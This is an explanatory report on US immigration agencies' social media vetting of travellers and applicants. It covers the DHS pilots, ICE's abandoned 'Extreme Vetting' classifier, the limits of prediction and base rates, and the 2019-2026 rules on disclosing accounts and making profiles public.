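# Automated social media vetting in immigration decisions and its effect on speech

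## What social media vetting is and where software enters it

In social media vetting, immigration authorities check a person's online posts and accounts as part of a decision, which can be anything from whether to allow a short tourist trip to whether to grant citizenship. An official can do this by hand. In automated vetting, software finds the accounts, searches the posts, or flags and scores them before a person reviews them, and sometimes no person does. Unlike passport and fingerprint checks, vetting largely examines speech, which raises the question of whether people will write fewer or blander posts if they expect officials to read them.

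### Four points at which officials read posts

The US government collects social media data at nearly every stage of the immigration process, according to *The Government's Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the practice. An imaginary applicant, Ana, will illustrate these stages. She is an engineer from Brazil with a place on an American doctoral programme. She posts photographs on Instagram under her own name, argues about politics in Portuguese on X under a pseudonym, and has a Facebook account she has not opened in years.

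Her first check comes when she applies for a student visa. Since 2019 the State Department has required applicants for temporary visas to list the social media usernames, but not the passwords, they have used in the previous five years. The rule affects about 14 million people a year. A consular officer then does what the department calls an online presence review, and issues or refuses the visa. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) lists the visa classes under review, including students, and adds foreign journalists from 1 October 2026. Students must also set their profiles to "public", as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *Trump Administration Plans Notable Changes to Visa Vetting*. A Portuguese tourist would need only an ESTA, the online travel authorisation for visitors from visa-waiver countries. The ESTA form has included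 an optional question about social media usernames since 2016, and in December 2025 the government proposed making it compulsory.

At the airport, an officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decides whether Ana may enter. The Brennan Center reports that a 2018 policy lets CBP officers look through any traveller's phone or laptop without a warrant or any suspicion. Officers are supposed to keep the device offline, but apps store some content on it, including direct messages that have already loaded. To copy and analyse the contents with forensic tools, officers need a supervisor's approval and reasonable suspicion of a legal violation or a "national security concern". This search exposes Ana's private messages more than her other checks do, because those mainly use what she has made public. If she refuses the search, CBP can turn her away.

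Some years later Ana applies for permanent residence (a green card) from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which also decides on work permits, asylum and citizenship. USCIS's *Generic Clearance for the Collection of Social Media Identifier(s) on Immigration Forms* (2025) set out a plan in November 2025 to ask for five years of handles on nine forms. The agency expected about 3.5 million responses a year. The instructions cover inactive and deleted accounts, so Ana would have to list the forgotten Facebook page as well as the pseudonym. USCIS would not reject her merely for leaving the question blank, but it warns that a blank may delay the case or make it impossible to establish her eligibility. A wilful falsehood about something material, however, makes an applicant inadmissible. According to the *30-Day Public Comment Response Matrix* (2025), the agency's replies to critics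 of the plan, an officer who finds something damaging would generally confront the applicant with it before denying the benefit, except in discretionary denials overseas.

Monitoring continues for as long as Ana stays. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of CBP and USCIS, runs a programme called Continuous Immigration Vetting. According to the Brennan Center, a CBP system checks for new matches in government data and passes the results to ATLAS, which applies automated rules to assess security risks, based partly on social media. DHS keeps each immigrant's file, including social media handles, for 100 years, even if the person becomes a citizen.

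Monitoring can lead to consequences more severe than a refused application. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by the United Auto Workers and two other unions, alleges that DHS analysts forward reports on noncitizens' views to the State Department, where officials up to the Secretary consider cancelling visas. The government is contesting the suit, but the legal consequences the complaint cites are set out in statute. Either visa revocation or a finding by the Secretary of State that the person's presence may have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences" can make a noncitizen already in the country deportable. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, can then arrest and detain the person during the removal case.

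### From a username to a decision

Each of these checks involves a similar series of steps. Agencies do not carry out every step in every case, and a single officer with a browser may handle the whole process. Going through the steps in order helps show where automation is used and where mistakes occur.

The first step is collecting handles. Software contributes little here beyond a form and a database, and the errors are mostly human. Ana may forget an account, mistype a username, or leave out the pseudonym because she fears what an officer would make of it. Next, someone has to match accounts to the person. USCIS calls this step labour-intensive and argues that asking for handles will reduce "mis-associations", meaning posts credited to the wrong applicant. Software can speed up the matching by comparing names, photographs, email addresses and phone numbers, and can find accounts that the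 applicant never listed. A wrong match undermines every later step, however careful, because the posts under review belong to someone else.

The third step is gathering the posts. A program can copy years of public material in minutes, which no officer could do by hand, but the copy is incomplete. It may include Ana's half of an argument without the message she was answering, or a joke without the photograph it depended on. Other people also sometimes take over accounts. USCIS acknowledges that hackers and others can manipulate or falsify what appears on social media, and says it treats posts as one type of evidence among several.

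Ana writes in Portuguese, so an English-speaking officer needs a translation. Machine translation provides one at almost no cost, and good systems handle a lot of idiom, but they can still mistranslate slang and irony. For example, a Brazilian who writes that a party *vai bombar* expects it to be a great success, but a clumsy translation or a crude keyword search of the original may wrongly turn up a reference to a bomb.

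Next, software searches the text for chosen words or classifies it by its apparent meaning. A keyword search treats a slogan the same way whether Ana endorses it, reports it or mocks it. A classifier can take account of the surrounding words, but its results depend on the examples it learned from and on who decided what counted as a match. A program then ranks people or posts, by score or by fixed rules, so that officers see those rated most worrying first. If officers have time for only part of the list, nobody reads the posts below the cut-off. A high rank also signals to officers, before they read anything, that something must be wrong.

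A human reader is supposed to catch these faults. An officer who opens the original thread, knows the language and has time can correct a bad match or a mistranslation, but one who sees only a flagged sentence in English has much less to work with and may rely on the flag. The decision comes after this review and also draws on interviews, database checks and the rest of the application. USCIS says that trained officers, not a computer system or algorithm, make that decision case by case. Its statement leaves open how much the earlier steps shaped what the officer saw.

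### Search tools, classifiers and summaries

The term "AI vetting" covers programs that do quite different things. A search tool returns whatever matches a query, such as a name, a phrase or a face, and the user decides what the results mean. A classifier assigns a text, an image or a person to a category such as "supports terrorism" or "does not", often with a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can process a whole profile and write a summary of its owner. Of the three, the summary leaves the officer furthest from the evidence. A poor search result is usually obvious once someone opens it, but a fluent summary may omit that a post was ironic, or include a claim that no post supports, and give the officer no reason to check.

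The best official description of a US tool for social media vetting is DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), an entry in the department's 2025 inventory of its AI uses. CBP bought the tool from a vendor and says it has been in operation since January 2025. The tool detects and translates text, recognises objects and images, and gives analysts possible matches to review in a single interface. It also finds accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know about, which an analyst then compares against government systems for "derogatory information". These are all searching and matching functions, and the entry does not mention the tool sorting people by opinion. The entry lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and operator training as still in progress, although the tool is already in use.

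DHS adds that the output is never the sole basis for action, but it also labels the tool "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) explains that the White House budget office reserves this term for AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Both descriptions can be true, because an output can weigh more than anything else in the file without being the only thing in it.

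According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* (2025), ICE uses a large language model to summarize tips from the public, giving analysts an overview of each tip before they read the details. This is routine use of automated summaries at an immigration agency, though tips are a different kind of text from an applicant's profile.

USCIS's position is less clear. In November 2025 the agency told commenters that it "does not use artificial intelligence for social media vetting". On 5 December it announced a new vetting centre in Atlanta in *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Establishes New Center to Strengthen Immigration Screening* (2025). Reviews there "will leverage state-of-the-art technologies, including artificial intelligence", according to a passage quoted in the law firm Miller Mayer's *USCIS Announces New ‘Vetting Center’*. The announcement concerns the future and may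 refer to records other than posts, so it does not show the November statement to be false. Even without AI, USCIS could still automate vetting, since fixed rules like those in ATLAS can sort cases without machine learning.

### Two kinds of error, and an effect that needs none

Suppose a classifier is used to detect support for terrorism, and Ana has quoted a militant group to condemn it. If the program flags her, that is a false positive, meaning that it flagged a person or post outside the category sought. A false negative occurs when the program misses a real supporter. Adjusting a filter to reduce one kind of error usually produces more of the other.

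The value of a flag also depends on the base rate and on precision. The base rate is the share of all the people screened who belong to the target category, and precision is the share of flagged people who do. Both are easy to confuse with overall accuracy. When the base rate is very low, as it probably is for terrorists among student visa applicants, a program can judge nearly everyone correctly and still have low precision, so that most of the people it flags are innocent.

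All these terms depend on there being a fact to check the answer against. Membership of an armed group is such a fact, at least in principle. A "hostile attitude" is much less so, because two conscientious officers may read the same angry post and disagree, and nobody can then say which of them is right.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or association because they fear consequences. It can occur even when the software makes no errors. Ana may delete her political account because she thinks the software will misclassify her posts, or because she thinks it will classify them correctly and the officer will dislike what she wrote. She may delete it even if no one would ever have looked at it. The UAW and its fellow plaintiffs allege that US citizens also keep quiet online to protect noncitizen relatives and colleagues.

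### The case for looking

The government's first argument for vetting is that it helps detect fraud. Applications consist largely of claims about identity, work, travel and family, and a public profile can contradict them. Ana's form, for example, may name an employer that doesn't appear on her professional page. The page may also list that employer, and USCIS stresses that posts can confirm an identity or support a claim as well as undermine it.

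The second reason is to prevent terrorism and other serious crime. USCIS argues that criminals and terrorists have sometimes revealed intentions on social media that did not appear in any government database. It therefore refuses to limit searches to people already under suspicion, because the searches are meant to find people it does not yet suspect. It adds that it reads only material that account holders have left public, and that anyone may read such material without a warrant.

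Both reasons rest on a state's wide power over admission. Foreigners abroad have no general right to enter, and the State Department describes a visa as "a privilege granted at the government's discretion, not an entitlement". On this view, the state may question applicants because they are requesting something it can refuse.

The fraud argument is the stronger of the two practical ones, because an officer can check a post about a job against payslips and with a phone call. Inferring intentions from opinions is much less certain. When commenters objected that DHS had never shown the collection to be necessary, USCIS replied that it would have "immediate practical utility" but gave no figures on frauds or threats found. The Brennan Center notes that the Biden White House had rejected a similar proposal from the first Trump administration, partly because the department had not adequately demonstrated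 that utility. Vetting may still find frauds and threats, but the case for it rests more on plausible examples than on published results.

### Executive Orders 14161 and 14188

The later US programmes get their mandate from two orders that President Trump signed in January 2025. One, Executive Order 14161 of 20 January, *Protecting the United States From Foreign Terrorists* (2025), declares a policy of protecting citizens from foreigners who plan terrorist attacks, threaten national security or "espouse hateful ideology". It requires the Secretary of State and the heads of the Justice Department, DHS and the intelligence community to restore a uniform baseline for vetting anyone who seeks a visa or immigration benefit. They must also vet "to the maximum degree possible" everyone who intends to enter or is already inside the country.

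Under the order's best-known phrase, the United States must ensure that foreigners do not bear "hostile attitudes toward its citizens, culture, government, institutions, or founding principles". That sentence covers people already admitted or otherwise present, while the sentence on visas concerns intent to harm Americans or the national interest. But by the summer of 2025, the Brennan Center reports, a State Department cable had used nearly the same words to direct consular officers to look for indications of hostility in student visa applicants' posts.

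Another provision directs officials to recommend measures against foreign nationals who call for "the overthrow or replacement of the culture" on which the republic stands, preach sectarian violence, or support foreign terrorists. The order does not define "hostile attitudes" or "hateful ideology", and it does not mention social media or artificial intelligence. Agencies made the connection to social media themselves. USCIS says it could not implement the order without applicants' social media handles, and CBP cited the order in support of its ESTA proposal. The order also requires agencies to act consistently with applicable law, so it cannot by itself create a new ground for refusing or deporting anyone.

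Executive Order 14188 of 29 January, *Additional Measures To Combat Anti-Semitism* (2025), is narrower on its face. It commits the government to using every suitable legal means to "prosecute, remove, or otherwise hold to account" those responsible for "unlawful anti-Semitic harassment and violence". The most important provision for vetting requires three cabinet secretaries to recommend ways of familiarising universities with the security grounds for barring foreigners, so that the institutions "may monitor for and report activities by alien students and staff". Where the law allows, these reports should lead to investigations and, if warranted, removal.

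The word "unlawful" ties the stated policy to conduct that breaks the law. The unions read the order more broadly because it reaffirms a 2019 order whose working definition of antisemitism includes examples of protected speech, such as comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis. They also point to the White House fact sheet issued with the order. As quoted in the UAW complaint, the president promises in it to cancel the student visas of "all Hamas sympathizers on college campuses", a category that can include people who have done nothing unlawful.

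## The first US pilots and the abandoned plan for a predictive classifier, 2015 to 2018

DHS had been experimenting with social media vetting for about a decade before the 2025 orders. It tried several search tools on refugees and visa holders in 2015 and 2016, with poor results. In 2017 ICE nevertheless asked industry for much more ambitious software that would predict whether a foreigner would commit crimes or contribute to society.

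### The pilots after San Bernardino

On 2 December 2015 Syed Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Malik had entered the country on a K-1 visa, which admits the fiancé(e) of a US citizen. Within two weeks of the attack, 25 senators asked DHS to expand its social media checks on visa applicants, and the department set up a task force under its intelligence chief. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, recounts this history in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017), its assessment of the pilots that followed.

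The Daily Beast's *Obama Team Did Some ‘Extreme Vetting’ of Muslims Before Trump*, which draws on internal reviews released under freedom of information law, dates the policy allowing USCIS to conduct social media checks to 2012 and the first small pilots to 2014. *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion* (Taylor and Rodríguez, 2016), a memo to the DHS Secretary from intelligence chief Francis Taylor and USCIS director León Rodríguez, describes what the agency added in December 2015. The new pilots covered K-1 entrants applying for green cards and certain Iraqi and Syrian refugees. Officers also began checking Facebook by hand as part of the enhanced vetting of Syrians.

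For the K-1 cases, USCIS compared three methods, according to internal reviews that USCIS (2020) released to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In the first, officers searched social media sites by hand. In the second, they used scores from a commercial product to pick cases for manual review. In the third, another commercial product filtered posts by location and keyword. By early 2016, then, the agency had already tried using software to choose which cases a person would read. USCIS blacked out the results and the names of the products.

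It ran the first refugee pilot as "an open-ended exploration with very flexible research parameters", since it had never used social media for screening on a large scale. It wanted to learn whether an automated search tool could find anything useful for deciding refugee applications. Officers sorted the applicants by whether they had a confirmed, likely or unconfirmed account, or none, and concluded that the group had little presence on the platforms the tool could reach.

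A second refugee pilot began in April 2016 and used a tool from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. Officials asked applicants to volunteer their usernames, then ran the names through the tool and also checked them by hand. DHS OIG reports that the tool had low "match confidence," meaning that the accounts it returned did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check the results manually. USCIS decided that the tool was not viable for automated screening and that manual review was better at identifying accounts.

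ICE started its own pilot in August 2016, using a different tool and monitoring people for longer. It screened visa applicants from selected countries and kept monitoring their accounts until they left the United States. Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, later told contractors that the monitoring looked for signs such as threats to public safety or ties to terrorist groups. If a visitor overstayed, agents could also use the person's posts to find and detain them.

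### What the pilots found

The public version of the Inspector General's report omits the number of accounts that each refugee pilot matched. The papers released with the Taylor and Rodríguez memo contain one tally, which records 17 yes, 2,474 no and 8 maybe under "Derogatory Found", a hit rate of about 0.7 percent. USCIS blacked out the name of the programme, so the figures may not come from any of these pilots. A "yes" also does not necessarily mean a security threat. Under draft guidance for USCIS officers from October 2017, in the same papers, potentially derogatory information includes evidence of terrorist activity, marriage fraud, a username that refers to violence, and a post that contradicts the application.

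In *People Are Worried About DHS Plans To Gather Social Media Info*, the BuzzFeed News reporter Flores (2017) describes briefing papers that USCIS prepared for the incoming Trump administration. In three refugee pilots, officers found applicants' accounts, but the content gave no clear links to national security concerns, even for applicants the agency had found to be a security threat. Because USCIS had already reached a conclusion about those applicants, they offered a rough test for false negatives. The groups may have been small, and people with something to hide may post little in public. Still, the finding counts against the main security argument for vetting, that posts reveal dangers missing from government records.

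By November 2016, according to the papers The Daily Beast obtained, USCIS had not refused anyone "solely or primarily" because of social media. In a small number of cases, posts had given officers questions to pursue. The agency's Social Media Branch had 20 full-time staff and cost about $3 million a year. Staffing cost an average of $48.70 per refugee application, nearly three times the staffing cost of an FBI name or fingerprint check.

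Automation was supposed to lower that cost, but Facebook's technical restrictions kept every commercial tool that USCIS tested from extracting meaningful content. People therefore had to do much of the reading, without guidelines on what in a post counted as a national security indicator.

Wrong matches remained a problem after the pilots. ACLU of Tennessee's *New Documents Underscore Problems Social Media Vetting Immigrants* criticises the agency for failing to ensure that an account belonged to the applicant. The October 2017 draft guidance tells fraud officers to explain why they believe an account is the applicant's, and interviewing officers to verify this. But it also allows fraud officers to pass on material they cannot clearly attribute, for instance because relatives share an email address or phone. An applicant who credibly says that a post is someone else's may then face questions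 about their relationship with that person, so a wrong match can widen the inquiry.

The Inspector General criticised DHS for having no way of knowing whether social media vetting could work. The inspectors judged the pilots against guidance from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under that guidance, a pilot should have measurable objectives, standards for judging performance and a plan for evaluating the results. USCIS had not specified how many confirmed accounts would count as success in the first refugee pilot, or what level of match confidence the DARPA tool needed to reach. ICE had chosen some measurable criteria but had no plan for using them to judge its pilot. The inspectors also could not evaluate the pilots' policies and procedures, because DHS had not written any.

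DHS accepted the recommendation to set such standards. It pointed out that when the task force began, neither government nor industry could screen social media on a large scale. It also gave the inspectors an independent test of the tools in January 2017, too late for their analysis. They thought the test's metrics might be useful in future pilots, but kept the recommendation open until DHS could show them its standards. Within months, ICE asked contractors for a much larger system.

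### What ICE asked industry to build

ICE sent its plan, which it called the Extreme Vetting Initiative, to contractors in June 2017. The next month, Homeland Security Investigations hosted a two-day event for interested companies in Arlington, Virginia. The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump’s “Extreme Vetting” Program* (2017) found IBM, Booz Allen Hamilton, LexisNexis and Deloitte on the sign-in sheets.

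ICE's statement of objectives, quoted by The Intercept, required the system to assess an applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and ability to contribute to national interests. The system also had to predict whether the applicant "intends to commit criminal or terrorist acts" after arrival. Cato Institute's *ICE Extreme Vetting Plan Threat Civil Liberties* traces the language about contributing to society to an executive order that President Trump signed early in his first term. The order asked several agencies for "a process to evaluate" these qualities, and ICE turned that into a requirement for contractors.

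Much of the rest was the ordinary work of pursuing people who had overstayed or broken the terms of their visas. The unit in charge reviewed more than a million leads a year and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. Homeland Security Investigations wanted the contractor to generate at least 10,000. It also wanted analysts to search news sites, blogs, academic websites, Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn from "unattributed computers", which would not reveal who was searching. The contractor would build on the 2016 pilot with a single system covering each visa holder from application to departure.

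Homeland Security Investigations listed four performance objectives in its slides for the event, *Industry Day* (2017). The contract should centralise vetting to reduce the backlog, produce fuller case files, allow continuous review of visitors for changes in their "risk profile", and automate slow manual work without loss of data quality. The system should also be "making determinations via automation if the data retrieved is actionable". "Actionable" here probably meant worth an investigator's time rather than sufficient grounds for removal, but software would still have decided which people came to an investigator's attention.

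In *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017), Homeland Security Investigations told vendors to plan for more than 1.5 million records a year and to supply the platform for automated vetting themselves. When one company asked whether the system would also continuously vet permanent residents, the agency put off answering.

### The agency's reasons

ICE's first reason was that the State Department was receiving between 35,000 and 50,000 applications for temporary visas every day. ICE described its own vetting as fragmented, slow and labour-intensive. It also complained, in a document quoted in The Next Web's *Trump administration wants racist AI for ‘Extreme Vetting Initiative’* (2017), that existing methods produced too little "high-value derogatory information".

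Another reason was that a check made before someone travels cannot detect a later change. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Coalition Letter to DHS Opposing Extreme Vetting Initiative*, written by the plan's critics, quotes the agency's concern about "emerging risks, such as radicalization, that may occur after an individual arrives". This is a fair argument for repeating some checks, but it does not show that posts would reveal such a change.

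ICE also believed the technology existed. In Homeland Security Investigations' *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017), officials noted that private companies already looked for "outliers and potential causes of risk" and said they wanted to do the same for national security. They hoped to award the contract in fiscal year 2018 and to move away from traditional procurement, in which the government knows what it wants and writes the specifications.

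That flexibility makes sense for a search tool, because a vendor may know better than the agency how to index a million records. But the customer has to decide what a classifier should detect, and ICE had not done so. When asked what "value-added information" it needed beyond what it already had, the agency replied that it was seeking recommendations from industry.

### Predicting something nobody had defined

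In November 2017 a group of computer scientists and other technical experts asked DHS to abandon the plan. They argued in an open letter that no computational method could provide "reliable or objective assessments" of the traits ICE wanted to measure, because nobody had defined those traits in a measurable way. Developers would have to measure proxies for them instead. A coalition of civil society groups quoted the experts in its own letter (the Brennan Center published a copy) and added that no American law defines a "positively contributing member of society" or what it means to "contribute to national interests".

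The objection follows from how such a program learns. According to the coalition letter published by Human Rights Watch (2017), ICE had machine learning in mind. To build a predictive program this way, developers usually gather past cases, label each with its outcome, and have the program find features that distinguish the labels. They then test it on cases it has not seen. Both steps depend on the labels. A bank can label past loans as repaid or not, but ICE had no comparable record of which past immigrants had contributed positively to society, and people disagree about what such a record should include.

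Income would be a convenient proxy for contribution to society, since tax records already contain it. Ana, living on a doctoral stipend, would then score below a currency trader, however valuable her research was. Arrest records would partly reflect where the police patrol. If developers treated criticism of US foreign policy as a sign of a threat to national interests, the program would penalise dissent. Testing would not expose the problem, because the test cases would carry the same proxy labels, so a program that predicted income almost perfectly would appear to predict contribution to society just as well.

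Someone still has to decide what counts as a right answer, however well a classifier recognises slang or irony, so better language software does not solve this problem.

Crime and terrorism are easier to define, at least once someone has acted. But terrorist attacks by visa holders are very rare, so there are few examples to learn from and precision is hard to achieve. ICE expected 1.5 million records a year. Suppose that 150 of them, or one in 10,000, belong to people planning an attack, which is almost certainly too high. Suppose also that a program detects 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else, which would be remarkable performance on social media posts. It would flag 135 planners and about 15,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

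The available records would also have been skewed. ICE could observe what people did in the United States only if they had been allowed in, so wrongful refusals would never appear in the data as mistakes. Records of past investigations would reflect whom agents chose to pursue as well as who had done something wrong, and a program trained on them would repeat those choices.

The comparison with private industry was misleading. A card company looking for fraud sees many transactions, and customers soon report the ones they did not make, so the company can check and correct its predictions. Searching for outliers does not require labelled cases, but it finds unusual people, and a visa applicant may be unusual because she writes in a rare language or has lived in five countries.

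There is a good argument for automating the parts of the job that have a checkable answer, such as whether a visitor's visa has expired and whether the person has left. ICE's plan included plenty of that work. Its defenders could point out that an agency with a million leads has to set priorities somehow, that officers also rely on vague ideas of risk, and that a program would at least apply the same rule to everyone. But consistency would have helped little with predictions about character and intent. The program would have applied the same unsupported guess to more than a million records a year and made it look like a measurement by expressing it as a score.

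### The retreat of 2018

One vendor had warned ICE that the ACLU had stopped a similar FBI project five years earlier. Officials wrote, in an answer The Intercept published, "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't." In November 2017, after the experts' letter, ICE was still asking software companies for algorithms to assess the threat posed by visa holders and to monitor the social media of those it considered high-risk. Joseph (2017) reported in *Extreme digital vetting moves forward under new name* that the plan had been renamed by then.

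Six months later, ICE dropped the requirement for machine learning or other automated prediction from its request to contractors and emphasized human oversight instead, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug High Tech Extreme Vetting* (2018), which cites press reports. *Extreme Vetting Initiative FOIA*, a page by Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group seeking records on the plan, adds that ICE said it would not use automated search tools to generate leads for investigation.

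ICE instead wanted to buy mainly the work of human analysts. This was close to what it already had, since officials had told vendors in 2017 that the two contracts they hoped to replace consisted mostly of analyst support. Analysts could interpret a post in context, but they still had to work out which accounts belonged to whom, the step at which the DARPA tool had failed. From 2019 the State Department made matching accounts to people easier by requiring visa applicants to list their accounts.

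## The duty to hand over account names: US visas and visa-free travel

When the US government first asked travellers for their account names, answering was optional. On 19 December 2016, in the last weeks of the Obama administration, the White House budget office approved a new field on the ESTA form and its paper equivalent. CBP's memo *Social Media Data Field Added to Form I-94W* gives the wording as "(Optional) Please enter information associated with your online presence". Travellers could enter a provider, such as Facebook or Snapchat, and a username. Within three years the State Department required nearly all visa applicants to answer a version of the question.

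### The 2019 list

The compulsory question grew out of a March 2017 executive order in which President Trump told four agencies to tighten the vetting of visa applicants. The State Department published its proposal a year later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruling on a challenge to the rule in *Doc Society v. Blinken* (2023), wrote that about 10,000 comments raised concerns about free speech, privacy and whether the collection would work. The department replied that it would collect only what applicants had already shared publicly. It conceded that the rule would remove the anonymity some platforms offer, but argued that account names would help officers confirm identities and apply specific legal grounds for refusal.

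The new forms came into use on 31 May 2019. They cover 20 platforms, according to *Appeals Court Holds That Groups Lack Standing*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University that helped bring the challenge. Applicants must disclose pseudonymous accounts too, so Ana has to name her X account. The government can keep the answers indefinitely, share them among federal agencies and in some circumstances disclose them to foreign governments. An applicant who writes under a pseudonym for fear of her own government may worry more about that last possibility than about the consular officer.

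The 2019 rule did not require applicants to change their privacy settings, so an officer who looked up Ana's listed accounts could see her public posts but not those she had shared only with friends.

### What the government's own reviewers concluded

A federal agency needs approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, before asking the public a new question. One test is whether the answers will have "practical utility". OIRA approved the State Department's question in 2019 but was more skeptical of a similar request from DHS.

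In February 2020 DHS proposed to collect social media handles on nine USCIS forms and three travel forms, including ESTA, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP and USCIS collect individuals social media information*. OIRA refused the request in April 2021, after President Biden had taken office, partly because DHS had not proven that the information would be useful (Office of Management and Budget, 2021). It also noted that the president had rescinded the order behind the request. To try again, DHS would have to show that the utility outweighed the costs, "both monetary and social".

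DHS tried again in November 2021, this time with ESTA alone, when CBP proposed making the optional box mandatory to match the State Department's form. According to the journalist van der Velde (2026), in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*, OIRA spent 15 months on the request and in May 2023 recorded, without giving a reason, that CBP had removed the requirement.

On his first day in office, Biden ordered the State Department, DHS and the Director of National Intelligence to review how visa vetting used the handles the government already had, including whether they were useful. The agencies finished their report in October 2021, but the administration refused to release it. The Knight Institute sued for the records and obtained some of the documents behind the report.

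The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools the government's intelligence on terrorism, contributed the finding that using handles had "very little impact on improving the screening accuracy of relevant systems", as quoted in the Knight Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. In an April 2021 email chain, an official in the intelligence director's office worried that this wording would reflect badly on the usefulness of handles, and pointed out that outside groups planned to obtain the report. The officials then discussed "recrafting the language".

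In another email, an intelligence official acknowledged more bluntly that handles "add no value" to visa screening, according to *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (2026), a Just Security article by a Knight Institute staff member.

These remarks are the best available evidence on the 2019 rule, because they come from people who could see the results and had no obvious reason to play them down. They also match what USCIS found in its refugee pilots. The likely explanation is that checking a handle against a terrorism database helps only if the handle is already in it, and a person planning an attack can leave the incriminating account off the form.

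But the centre was measuring the accuracy of screening systems, so its figures would probably not include cases where a consular officer looks up an applicant's page and finds that a claimed employer is false. The full report may also be more favourable to the rule than the emails are. Either way, the State Department kept the question and told a court that it planned no "imminent changes".

In February 2026, with Trump back in office, OIRA approved a collection on immigration forms that Just Security describes as nearly identical to the one it had refused in 2021. OIRA did not explain publicly what had changed. In August the Knight Institute sued for the records of the 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2026 decisions.

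### From listing accounts to opening them

In June 2025 the State Department began telling applicants for student and exchange visas to set their social media profiles to "public". It has since extended this instruction and the accompanying online presence review three times. The department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their dependants. Another department notice, in March 2026, added many smaller visa classes.

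| In force from | Visa classes added | Who they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2025 | F, M, J | Students and exchange visitors |
| 15 December 2025 | H-1B, H-4 | Skilled workers and their dependants |
| 30 March 2026 | A-3, some C-3, G-5, H-3, K, Q, R, S, T, U | Domestic staff of diplomats and officials, trainees, fiancé(e)s, cultural exchange visitors, religious workers, witnesses, informants and crime victims |
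| 1 October 2026 | I, TN, TD | Foreign journalists; Canadian and Mexican professionals and their dependants |

The October extension became known through a leak. On 6 August, The Daily Signal's *Trump Expands Social Media Vetting for More Foreign Visas* described an internal memo. According to Lewis's Reuters report, *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (2026), the State Department would not confirm it, although the department's and the White House's X accounts both shared the article. The department officially announced the extension on 18 September. Its list does not include visas for ordinary tourists and business visitors, so those applicants must still name their accounts but have not been told to make them public.

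Making an account public is a much bigger demand than naming it. In 2019 the department reassured critics that it would see only what applicants had chosen to make public, but applicants have now largely lost that choice. If Ana makes her Instagram profile public, an officer can read years of posts she wrote for friends, along with replies from those friends, some of whom may be American citizens. Everyone else can read them too, including a former partner, a future employer and the Brazilian authorities. The department could in principle have asked applicants to give access to the consular officer alone. A public profile is also far easier for software to copy in bulk, though the September announcement does not mention software.

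Some of the newer groups have particular reasons to keep their profiles private. A woman who has testified against a trafficker may not want him to see where she is living. A reporter's list of followers and contacts can help identify confidential sources.

The State Department's September announcement does not explain how officers should treat an applicant who keeps an account private or has no accounts. It "instructs" applicants to make their profiles public but names no penalty for those who don't. IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) pointed out that the department also did not specify which posts could count against an applicant. The 2025 cable on student applicants, however, had mentioned hostility to the United States.

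In practice, officers have wide discretion. Under the announcement, every applicant must "credibly demonstrate eligibility", and regulations let officers demand more information whenever they think an application is inadequate. An officer who finds a locked profile can therefore hold the case until the applicant makes the profile public. An applicant who has no accounts faces a harder problem, because they can't easily prove it.

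All this reading takes time. Fredrikson, a law firm, passed on reports in 2026 of "immense backlogs" from the vetting of H-1B applicants.

### The ESTA proposal

Visitors from the 42 visa-waiver countries do not have to name their social media accounts or make them public. On 10 December 2025, CBP proposed requiring these visitors to provide "their social media from the last 5 years" in their ESTA applications (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)*, 2025). The Brennan Center (2026) and other civil liberties groups assumed in their comments that this meant account names and asked CBP to clarify.

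Under the same notice, CBP would also collect, "when feasible", phone numbers from the past five years, email addresses from the past ten, the names, birth dates and homes of close relatives, and biometrics including DNA. It would stop taking applications on its website and accept them only through a phone app.

CBP gives much more justification for closing the website than for the social media question. It reports that its staff found more than 8,000 invalid passport photos and over 2,400 poor-quality scans of passport pages, and it suspects that some applicants upload bad images on purpose to avoid facial comparison. For the social media question, it cites only Executive Order 14161. OIRA demanded more justification from DHS in 2021, though it may not do so in 2026.

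CBP expects about 14.5 million ESTA applications a year through the app. If an officer spent five minutes on each applicant's accounts, the work would take 1.2 million hours a year, or the full-time work of roughly 600 people. According to *Social media screening proposed for ESTA* (Milliken, 2026), a primer for physicists, ESTA approval can come within minutes and takes three days at most. CBP would therefore have to use software for most of the sorting or leave most of the accounts unread. Its notice does not describe how it would review the answers.

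A mistake at this stage can make a traveller miss the event they planned to attend. Someone refused an ESTA can apply again, but Milliken warns that the new application will fail unless the person's circumstances have changed. The alternative is a visitor visa, which costs $185 and requires an interview. The wait for an interview exceeds 18 months at some consulates.

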